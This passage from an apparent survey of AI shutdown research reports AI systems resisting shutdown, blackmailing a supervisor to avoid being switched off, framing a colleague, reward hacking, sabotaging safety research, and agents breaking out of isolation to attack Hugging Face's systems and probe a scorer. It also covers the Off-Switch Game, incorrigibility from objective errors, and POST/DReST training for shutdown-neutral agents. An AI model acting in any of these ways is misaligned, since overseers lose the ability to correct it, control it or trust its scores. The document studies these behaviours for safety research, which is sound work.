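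Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, had rejected the premise in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. He doesn't generally expect training to produce one, because reward strengthens whatever processing in the neural network led up to it, and that processing need not have been about reward.

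In his example, a person presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Because the AI is handling rubbish when it is rewarded, training strengthens its habits of recognising rubbish, picking it up and putting it away. Later the AI learns what the button does and considers pressing it. It can predict that this would make it care more about buttons and less about rubbish, which is a bad result by its present values, so it leaves the button alone. The AI reasons like the rock-collecting agent, but through training instead of design, and the same drawback applies. Turner quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who remarks that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values.

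One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for people who passed on their genes, but most people don't make that their main goal. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes with it, such as reaching the goal, or reaching red objects if the goal is the only red thing in the room. Another objection is that some learning algorithms provably end up maximising reward. Turner answers that the proofs only hold if the agent tries every action, and a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself.

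The two sides are partly describing different agents. Turner wrote about algorithms that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without a model for predicting rewards. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but doesn't think real training produces anything like AIXI. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner suspects that whether reward is the target depends on how much of a system's thinking is a search through possible plans as it runs. If so, Cohen and colleagues' argument applies best to agents that predict their future reward and plan to increase it, and much less to those that only repeat what has worked.

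In a later essay, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early on, so training couldn't strengthen a desire for it. But a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one by itself. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose a higher reward signal over a completed task more than 70 per cent of the time, in many different settings, and try to influence the signal itself. Most of what people call reward hacking wouldn't count, because it involves models finding unintended ways to complete a task.

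Some readers doubted that this distinction matters much. In the forum discussion of *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one commenter mentioned an AI that had to speed up a calculation and overwrote the timer to show zero seconds. Another commenter classed the timer as an input to the reward, like a camera, which would make overwriting it a forgery. A third suggested that people avoid addictive drugs mainly because drugs are a poor way to get reward, and that many would wirehead if they could do so reliably.

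A shutdown reward can cause trouble even if Turner is right. Suppose that during training the coffee robot spills a cup, its owner tells it to shut down, it complies, and it receives a reward of 12. Training then strengthens whatever the robot did before the reward, which may include spilling the coffee. After enough episodes, the robot could develop a habit of provoking its owner without ever wanting the reward or thinking about where it came from.

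## Language models, reward hacking and shutdown instructions

The robot that learns to spill coffee is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether a real model learns similar behavior. Such an experiment would need to reward a language model for shutting down when asked, let it influence whether anyone asks, and count how often it provokes the request. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) comes fairly close, since it tries to make a very small model more willing to accept shutdown. But it adjusts the model's internal calculations instead of rewarding it, and the model only chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented scenarios.

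There is more evidence about parts of the problem. Researchers have trained models on rewards the models could get by cheating, interrupted them halfway through a task, and let them leave a conversation.

### Rewarding models for cheating

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that could be passed without solving the problem, and the models learned to do so. As Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*, these models then reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research in other settings. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other kinds that nobody trained.

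Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, which anyone can download. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so honest solutions would generally fail. The model could still pass by cheating, and its instructions included hints about how. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny combined ten measures of misbehaviour into one score, which rose to between 0.25 and 0.36 in five of these runs. The score did not rise like this in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

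They then repeated the training with a small addition to the instructions, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still learned to cheat, but scored about the same on the misbehaviour tests as models that had never learned to. MacDiarmid and colleagues had already found that this method, called inoculation prompting, worked on Anthropic's models.

The reward was the same with and without the extra words. A likely explanation is that the model already associates cheating with being a bad AI. If its instructions don't allow cheating, each reward for a successful cheat also strengthens that wider association. If they do, the model is only following instructions, so it has less to learn about what sort of AI it is.

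To see whether they could give the permission in advance, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to speak favourably of reward hacking and kept to this view when they argued with it. But when it then learned to cheat, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55. This was worse than the models trained without the documents, the opposite of what its stated opinions suggested.

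This suggests that the effect of a shutdown reward could depend on the wording of the instructions as well as the size of the reward. Suppose two models both learn to provoke their operators because they get a reward of 12 for complying afterwards. If one model's instructions permit provocation and the other's forbid it, the two might behave very differently in other situations. But permission wouldn't stop the provocation, which the designer wanted to prevent.

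The evidence on wording is also less settled than it looks from these results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings on four open models. One set of instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them. The models still learned to cheat in most runs, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The four runs with the most serious examples had average misbehaviour rates of 4 to 6.4 per cent, and the largest model barely changed.

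When Golechha and colleagues tested different wordings, the instruction that invited the model to cheat produced the highest average rate of misbehaviour. This conflicts with Anthropic's result, but a reply in the comments on their post agrees that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much. Inoculation prompting has one independent confirmation and one inconclusive test.

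### Framing a colleague

One test in these studies resembles an engineered request more closely than most shutdown experiments do. The model plays an assistant at a trading firm. It learns from emails that if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, the board will expand the AI trading programme, which would increase the AI's own returns and influence. The model can invent a violation and frame someone for it.

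A model that frames a colleague harms that person so that other people will make a decision that benefits the AI. An agent with a large shutdown reward could do something similar by staging an accident so that its operators press the shutdown button. Golechha and colleagues found that a small model, Olmo 7B, framed the colleague in 65 per cent of tests after one training run and 39 per cent after another. The rates for a larger version were 25 and 15 per cent. These models had learned about the cheats from artificial documents before they learned to use them.

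The results show that some trained models will manipulate a human decision when the scenario gives them something to gain, but not that a shutdown reward would give a model that motive. The scenario offers the AI more influence, as many stories about dangerous AI do. A model that harms people in order to be switched off would be acting out a much less familiar story.

### Counting a cheat as a success

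Models also cheat in tests whose designers did not intend to allow it. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model had exploited a fault in the test or used a forbidden method.

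| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It also thought the prompts and the exact wording of a task could affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

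Anyone testing a shutdown reward would face a similar choice about what to count. If they recorded only whether the agent shut down after a request, an agent that provoked requests and then complied would have a perfect record. The testers would also have to look at what happened before each request and decide whether the agent had provoked it.

### An attack to learn about the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which some of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did and why. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

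Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Working together, they soon found how to produce the answers the test asked for. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers and disqualify them. According to METR, the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

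This is some evidence that trained systems can reason about how people score them and go to great lengths to influence the result. It doesn't settle whether reward itself becomes their goal. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't normally do this, although some of these agents thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

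The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. The incident makes it harder to assume that an agent with a large shutdown reward would use only harmless ways to get it. But nobody had offered these agents a reward for shutting down, so they had nothing to gain by provoking a shutdown request.

METR's account of the models' motives is provisional. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse. They relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis and say the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove private information from the report, but METR says nothing else important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes it.

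### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Experiments on shutdown have mostly tested whether models resist it. Early ones relied on what models wrote about themselves. A 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, summarised in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, found that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. But a model's answers to a questionnaire may not match its behaviour.

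In Palisade Research's study *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the instructions told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the instructions made clear that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instructions put shutdown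 above "literally any other instruction".

The usual reply is that the instructions conflicted. The models were asked to finish the problems and told of a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, but nobody had said which mattered more. A team at Google DeepMind rewrote the instructions to give shutdown the highest priority and explain how to comply. Resistance disappeared in the three models tested, even when the team said it would wipe the model and replace it with a better one.

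A small replication supports both findings. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, although its instructions told it to allow shutdown. Palisade had found 23.4 per cent in the same condition, with ten times as many runs. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, the model never resisted in another 100 runs. (That many runs without a single failure still leaves room for a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.)

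This makes it unlikely that these models were protecting themselves for their own sake. The coffee robot wasn't either when it jammed its switch, and a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems does so for much the same reason. But a language model takes most of its goal from its instructions, so one more sentence can change what it is trying to do. This helps the operator, who usually can't rewrite a theoretical agent's task utility so easily. However, the operator has to foresee the conflict to write that sentence, and with Grok 4 a fairly clear sentence wasn't enough.

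Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about Palisade's results: nothing harmful depended on the shutdown, the study covers only one task, the problem lies largely with one model, Grok 4, and clearer instructions remove it. The third reason is the weakest, because Grok 4 stands out only among models told to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, two models from another company resisted almost as often as Grok 4 or more often.

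In Palisade's study, the models interfered with the switch. In one of Anthropic's own tests, a model could try to influence a person instead. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

This test is direct evidence that a model may try to stay on by manipulating somebody's decision about whether to shut it down. An agent that wanted to be shut down could use the same threat to demand a shutdown. The test doesn't show how likely that is, because the model had no reason to want to be shut down.

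### Genuine requests and forged ones

Most of the models in Palisade's study were from 2025. In October 2026, Biyani and colleagues published a test of seven newer ones on a much wider range of tasks. They took records of software work, cut them off at different points, inserted one of six shutdown requests and asked each model to respond. They used 50 tasks from each of three collections and ran 63,000 tests in total.

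A model may ignore a request because it suspects the request is forged. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the models a tool for checking the operator's digital signature. With this tool, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests in one collection, 1.4 per cent in another and 3.6 per cent in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The researchers also ran smaller tests without the tool, and some in which the request was hidden in a file the model had to read for its task. The correct response to a hidden request was to carry on with the task.

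| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without check | Obeyed hidden requests, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

When models had no way to check shutdown requests, those that obeyed their operators most reliably were also the easiest for somebody else to stop. Fable 5 complied with every request when it could check them, but failed to comply with 23 per cent when it couldn't, which looks more like caution about the sender than attachment to the task. A test that gave models no way to check requests would have counted this caution as resistance.

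Suspicion about the shutdown request doesn't explain every failure to comply. In the collection of real developer sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the request and confirmed that it was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in that collection, the model gave the task's greater importance as its reason. In nearly a fifth, the model agreed to stop but then chose the option to postpone shutdown, apparently by mistake, so the headline failure rate overstates how often models resisted.

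The wording of the request affected the results too. One request included a warning that the model had used 95 per cent of its budget for producing text, and an instruction to stop. Kimi K3 wrote in response, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Rates were lowest in all three collections when a message said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the work. The theory would predict this, because an agent gains nothing by finishing work that has lost its value. But there may be another explanation, because in the developer sessions an order from a human overseer that didn't mention cancellation produced rates almost as low.

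The models may also have known that this was a test. AI judges put the average probability of being an evaluation at about 95 per cent or more for tests built from standard benchmarks. For tests built from developer sessions, they put it at 79 per cent, close to the 81 per cent for records of real use.

This experiment covers only the last step of Soares and colleagues' three-step model, because the shutdown request arrives whatever the model has done before. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would appear fully compliant. An agent that had tricked its operator into asking would also appear fully compliant. Biyani and colleagues suggest future tests in which the model can influence whether and when a request comes. Such tests could detect models that provoke requests as well as models that prevent them, if some of the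 models also stood to gain from shutdown.

### Models that can leave

The closest thing to a model choosing to stop comes from research on AI welfare. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) let models leave a conversation by calling a tool, writing a particular phrase, or answering a question about whether they wanted to go. Nobody had deliberately trained the models to leave or rewarded them for it.

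Three small and medium-sized open models continued real conversations between people and chatbots, and left them between 0.28 and 32 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the method. These figures are probably too high, because other models had begun the conversations, which could inflate the rate by up to four times, and because 22 per cent of the departures recorded with the direct question were false. Correcting for both lowers the estimate to between 0.06 and 7 per cent.

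The models left conversations when users were abusive or asked for something harmful, but also for less obvious reasons. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, sometimes left after a user corrected it and it no longer appeared confident that it could give accurate information. Leaving also differed from refusing, since jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) made models refuse less often but tended to make them leave more often.

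A model that gives up after a mistake is a little like the robot that jumps into the pit, since both stop when carrying on looks unpromising. The robot's reward explains why it jumps, but nobody knows why the model ends the conversation. Doing so is also much less final than shutdown, because the same model goes on talking to other people.

Letting a model end conversations can make it less useful, which is also what Goldstein and Robinson's critics feared about shutdown-seeking agents. Ensign and colleagues note that users of Microsoft's Bing Chat complained that it ended conversations too often. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a similar tool in 2025, but told it to use the tool only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect the conversation.

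All these models could end the conversation themselves, so they had no reason to manipulate the user into ending it. An experimenter could remove the tool that let them leave and end the conversation only if the user asked. If models that had often chosen to leave then became ruder or less helpful, that would be a first sign that they were trying to make the user ask.

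## Objectives that put no fixed price on shutdown

In most of the designs so far, the agent's behaviour depends on how much a shutdown request is worth compared with its work. Two other designs don't fix that value. In the first, the agent is unsure what people want, so a shutdown request gives it useful information about that. In the second, training leaves the agent with no preference about when it shuts down.

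### A request as information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study the first design in a simple model, the Off-Switch Game. A robot is considering an act. It wants to do whatever is best for a human, but it doesn't know how much the act is worth to her. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human
- propose the act and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

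Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the act is worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −15. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0. If the human knows whether the act is good or bad and never makes a mistake, she allows it when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot waits and does not disable its switch.

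The robot would still wait if it were 99 per cent sure that the act was good, because waiting would be worth 9.9 and acting 9.75. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the act could turn out good or bad.

The robot also has no reason to make the human press the switch, because a press is useful only when it stops a bad act. If the robot frightened her into pressing every time, it would get 0 instead of 6. Any harm it did to her would also count against it, because it is trying to maximise her utility.

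All this requires the human's decision to depend on what the act is worth. If lightning tripped the switch at random, waiting would be worth a weighted average of the act's expected value and zero. That average can't exceed the larger of the two, so the robot would never gain by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the results on utility indifference, where the agent gains nothing by leaving its switch alone.

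### When the robot stops deferring

People make mistakes, and the robot takes this into account. Let p be the robot's probability that the act is good, and e the chance that the human makes the wrong decision. Compared with acting at once, waiting changes the robot's expected utility by

gain = (1 − p) × (1 − e) × 15 − p × e × 10

The first part is the harm the human prevents when she rightly stops the act, and the second is the benefit she loses when she wrongly stops it.

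| Robot's probability that the act is good | Human's error rate | Acting at once | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | 0 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 0% | 8.75 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.75 | 7.45 |

In the last row, the robot bypasses the human. At that level of confidence it defers only if she errs less than about 7.3 per cent of the time.

Bypassing the human can be the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly 95 per cent sure will also bypass the human, in exactly the cases where she needs the switch.

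If the act looks bad on balance and the human is unreliable, the robot has a reason to switch itself off. Suppose the chance that the act is good is only 40 per cent and the human errs 40 per cent of the time. Acting is worth −5 and waiting for the human's decision −1.2. Both are worse than shutting down, so the robot shuts down. It does this without being rewarded for shutdown, because it expects either alternative to do more harm than good.

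Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did much of their analysis assuming that the robot's beliefs are bell-shaped and that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the robot does for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot with no uncertainty never defers to an imperfect human, because it already knows which option is better and waiting might lead to the worse one.

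A robot's uncertainty usually falls as it learns, and the human's switch may not be its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide. If the robot starts at 60 per cent and the human errs 20 per cent of the time, waiting for her is worth 3.6, while disabling the switch and learning the answer reliably elsewhere is worth 6. Arbital describes a related difficulty, the "problem of fully updated deference", in which a robot that has learned everything the human could tell it has no further reason to defer to her decision.

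Keeping the robot unsure makes it less useful. Suppose the evidence justifies 95 per cent confidence, but the designer programs the robot to stay at 60 per cent. It then waits for a human who errs 20 per cent of the time, and its average payoff is 7.45 instead of the 8.75 it would get by acting without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows faster when the robot has more acts to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

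Even a rational human may know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the robot may then do best by not deferring. Suppose the robot has tested a program and knows that running it would be worth 10. Its owner hasn't seen the test, and most such programs fail, so she would sensibly switch the robot off. The robot gets 0 if it waits for her decision and 10 if it runs the program. She can't tell this robot from one that has misread its test.

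The proof that the robot defers also relies on the theorem that free information never makes an expected utility maximiser worse off. The philosopher Sven Neth questions this step in *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), which Thorstad cites as a challenge to the design. Neth argues that an agent might not value learning, as some theories of risk-averse choice allow. Even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people want. This uncertainty has the same effect as human error in the table. If the robot thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the human's decision is wrong, it bypasses her at 95 per cent confidence even if she never makes a mistake.

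### A mistake in what the robot is unsure about

Soares and colleagues wanted a shutdown button because programmers may make mistakes when they write the agent's objective. In the Off-Switch Game, the robot doesn't know what the human wants, but its programmers have correctly described the possibilities. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey asks what happens if that description is wrong.

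In his example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on preferences that only the human knows. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error that causes the robot to value the −50 outcome at +54.

The faulty robot is still unsure what the human wants, but it thinks the gamble is worth either 2 or 54, and both are better than the safe option or shutting down. Nothing the human says can change its choice, because she can only tell it which of the two values is correct. It takes the gamble and carries on even if she then orders it to shut down. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and the gamble is bad, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever instructions she gives.

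The human does better if the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order without weighing whether to. She can recommend the safe option and order a shutdown if the robot ignores her, so her average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route on which nobody can give the order, it takes that route. A large shutdown reward makes the faulty robot stop, but it also stops a correctly programmed one, so the human gets nothing from either.

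Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem still holds, but it assumes that the robot's starting beliefs and its list of possible preferences are free of such errors. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so it should depend on as little as possible, perhaps one small piece of code that engineers can verify. Milli and colleagues propose a repair in which the robot follows the human's suggestions for a while and checks whether its model predicts them. Carey replies that a robot able to detect some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has an error of another kind.

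Thorstad's argument that a request is evidence of danger depends on the same mechanism. He thinks an agent that sometimes misjudges what people want is still far from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. In Carey's example, a single wrong sign is enough to turn the first kind of agent into the second. But the example is artificial and doesn't show how often a mistake would make an agent ignore every possible instruction.

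### Why ordinary preferences lead to interference

Thornley's design starts from three theorems about agents that can influence a shutdown button. The first, described earlier, is that an agent interferes with the button if it has any preference between what it expects to happen if the button is pressed and what it expects if it isn't.

The agent leaves the button alone only if it has no such preference, and the second theorem suggests that this will be rare. A useful agent has to tell better outcomes from slightly worse ones. Suppose it is indifferent between shutting down now and delivering 12 more cups of coffee. Because it prefers 13 cups to 12, it also prefers delivering 13 to shutting down. For the same reason, it prefers shutting down to delivering 11. A difference of one cup in either direction therefore gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

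The third theorem concerns how much the agent will give up to interfere. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off before the next one. With a discount factor of 0.9, its future rewards are worth 9, so it would give up as much as 0.9 now to remove that risk. With a factor of 0.99, they are worth 99, and it would give up as much as 9.9. Designers want patient agents because long projects yield their rewards late, but a more patient agent will sacrifice more to control its shutdown button.

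### Preferences only between runs of the same length

The second theorem relies on the agent's preferences being complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley avoids the theorems by giving up completeness. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens to an agent until it shuts down, and its length is the time until shutdown.

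A coffee robot that satisfies POST prefers six cups by noon to five cups by noon, and ten cups by evening to eight by evening. But it has no preference between any run that ends at noon and any run that ends in the evening.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose someone can't choose between becoming a teacher and becoming a nurse. If she is exactly indifferent, an extra £1 a year for teaching will make her choose it. If the extra £1 leaves her just as unable to choose, she lacks a preference but isn't indifferent. A designer who exactly balances the two branches produces an indifferent agent, which starts to interfere as soon as either branch improves. POST is meant to produce an agent that still lacks a preference after such an improvement.

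*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defines preference and lack of preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. When an agent that satisfies POST knows for certain what each option leads to, it picks a trajectory length at random and then does as well as it can in that time.

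An agent that picks its own shutdown time at random would be alarming, but real actions rarely fix that time. They change the chances of shutting down sooner or later. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule for these cases called Neutrality+. If options X and Y leave the same lengths possible, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

Here u(X | l) is how well the agent expects to do under X if its run has length l, and Σ sums this over all possible lengths. Ordinary expected utility multiplies each term by the probability of that length, but Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out, so the agent acts roughly like someone who is sure that nothing they do can affect when they will die.

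The agent with a shutdown reward of 12 and a task worth 10 shows the difference. Suppose the agent runs for a short time if it receives a shutdown request and for a long time if it doesn't. Suppose also that when the agent tries to prevent the request, there is still a tiny chance that it arrives, so both run lengths remain possible.

| Action | Utility if the run is short | Utility if the run is long | Sum | Expected utility |
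|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 12 | 10 | 22 | 10.2 |
| Preventing the request | 12 | 9.8 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
| Engineering the request | 12 | 9 | 21 | 11.7 |

An expected utility maximiser engineers the shutdown request, while the neutral agent works honestly. The neutral agent would still work honestly if the shutdown reward were 5 or 500, because the reward adds the same amount to every option's total. It would also work honestly if the task became worth 1,000, since honest work would then total 1,012 and preventing the request 1,011.8. The designer no longer has to find a safe range for the reward or keep it up to date.

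### Paying less for repeating a length

To train agents of this kind, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through the same small environment many times, collecting coins, and can't see or remember which lengths it chose before. On run number i, coins worth c earn it

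reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected at this length.

Dividing by m removes the advantage of the run length with more valuable coins. If the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long run, collecting the best coin for the chosen length gives c/m = 1 in both cases. An agent that collects a coin worth 2 in a long run gets only half as much.

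The other factor makes repetition less rewarding. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects the best coin. The agent earns 1 on its first run. On its second run, it earns 0.9^(1 − ½) ≈ 0.949 if it chooses the same length again, or 0.9^(0 − ½) ≈ 1.054 if it switches.

| How the agent chooses | Average total for two runs |
|---|---|
| Same length every time | 1.949 |
| Each length half the time, at random | 2.001 |
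| A different length each time | 2.054 |

Alternating between the lengths would earn the most, but the agent can't do it reliably because every run looks like the first, so the best it can do is choose at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward over two or more runs splits its choices evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible at each. The result assumes that the agent doesn't know its own history. An agent that found a clock or a log file could earn more by alternating, and would then learn to do that instead of choosing at random.

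### What the experiments found

The experiments measure two things. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is:

neutrality = −Σ p(l) × log₂ p(l)

With two lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1. An agent that picks one of them 90% of the time scores 0.47, and an agent that always picks the same length scores 0.

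In the 2024 study, simple agents learned to be both useful and neutral, but each was trained on only one grid. Cullen and colleagues studied whether neural networks would do the same in grids they hadn't seen. In their grids, an agent shuts down after a fixed number of steps, but it can delay the shutdown by stepping on a certain square. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. For comparison, they trained other agents with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins.

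They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of similar grids. The model could press the delay button or not, and collect the better coin, the worse coin or none.

| Trained system | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent, PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
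| Grid agent, A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.966 |

To the researchers' surprise, the DReST grid agents were also more useful than the ordinary agents in new grids, although the ordinary agents had done better in the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from learning the training grids too closely. The DReST agents' choices were still uneven, since a neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21 if the split is the same in every grid.

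The language model earned its near-perfect score on a fairly easy test. In training, the better coin could be worth up to 25 times as much as the worse one. In the test it was always worth less than twice as much, so the scores don't show whether the model would stay neutral when a longer run offered far more.

Choosing lengths at random in a puzzle is also quite different from leaving an off switch alone. Cullen and colleagues therefore gave the language model 100 scenarios in which influencing a human overseer brought a higher expected reward but reduced oversight. The model trained with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91 per cent of the time, and the DReST model 47 per cent. The second figure is hard to interpret, because a model that had only learned to choose at random between two attractive options would score about 50 per cent without having learned anything about overseers.

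The team's June 2026 revision, posted on LessWrong as *Towards shutdownable agents*, uses larger models and a better test. The team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 prompts covering 40 kinds of task, each with a best and a worst option for a short run and for a long run. They then tested the models on 500 prompts of a new type, in which the models could make an early shutdown less likely. Doing so always raised the expected score but lowered the score for every particular length, so an expected utility maximiser would do it and a neutral agent would not.

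| Model | Usefulness, before and after | Neutrality, before and after | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.009 → 0.998 | 62.0% → 29.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.944 → 1.000 | 0.709 → 0.999 | 41.8% → 22.7% |

Learning to choose at random can't explain the result here, because both models ended well below 50 per cent, and Llama started below that and fell further. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59.4 to 0.6 per cent for Qwen and from 53 per cent to zero for Llama.

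How reassuring this is depends on how the model picks its answers. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to each option. A system that always chose the most likely option would almost never influence its shutdown, but one that sampled from those probabilities, as language models often do, would still influence it in a fifth to a third of cases.

Further checks showed that the two models had learned slightly different rules. As the theory predicts, Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score at every length, was close to indifferent when it didn't affect the score, and tended to avoid it when it lowered the score. Llama had become reluctant to influence shutdown even when this would have improved its score at every length. Neutrality in training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the intended rule, even if Llama's mistake might seem the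 safer one.

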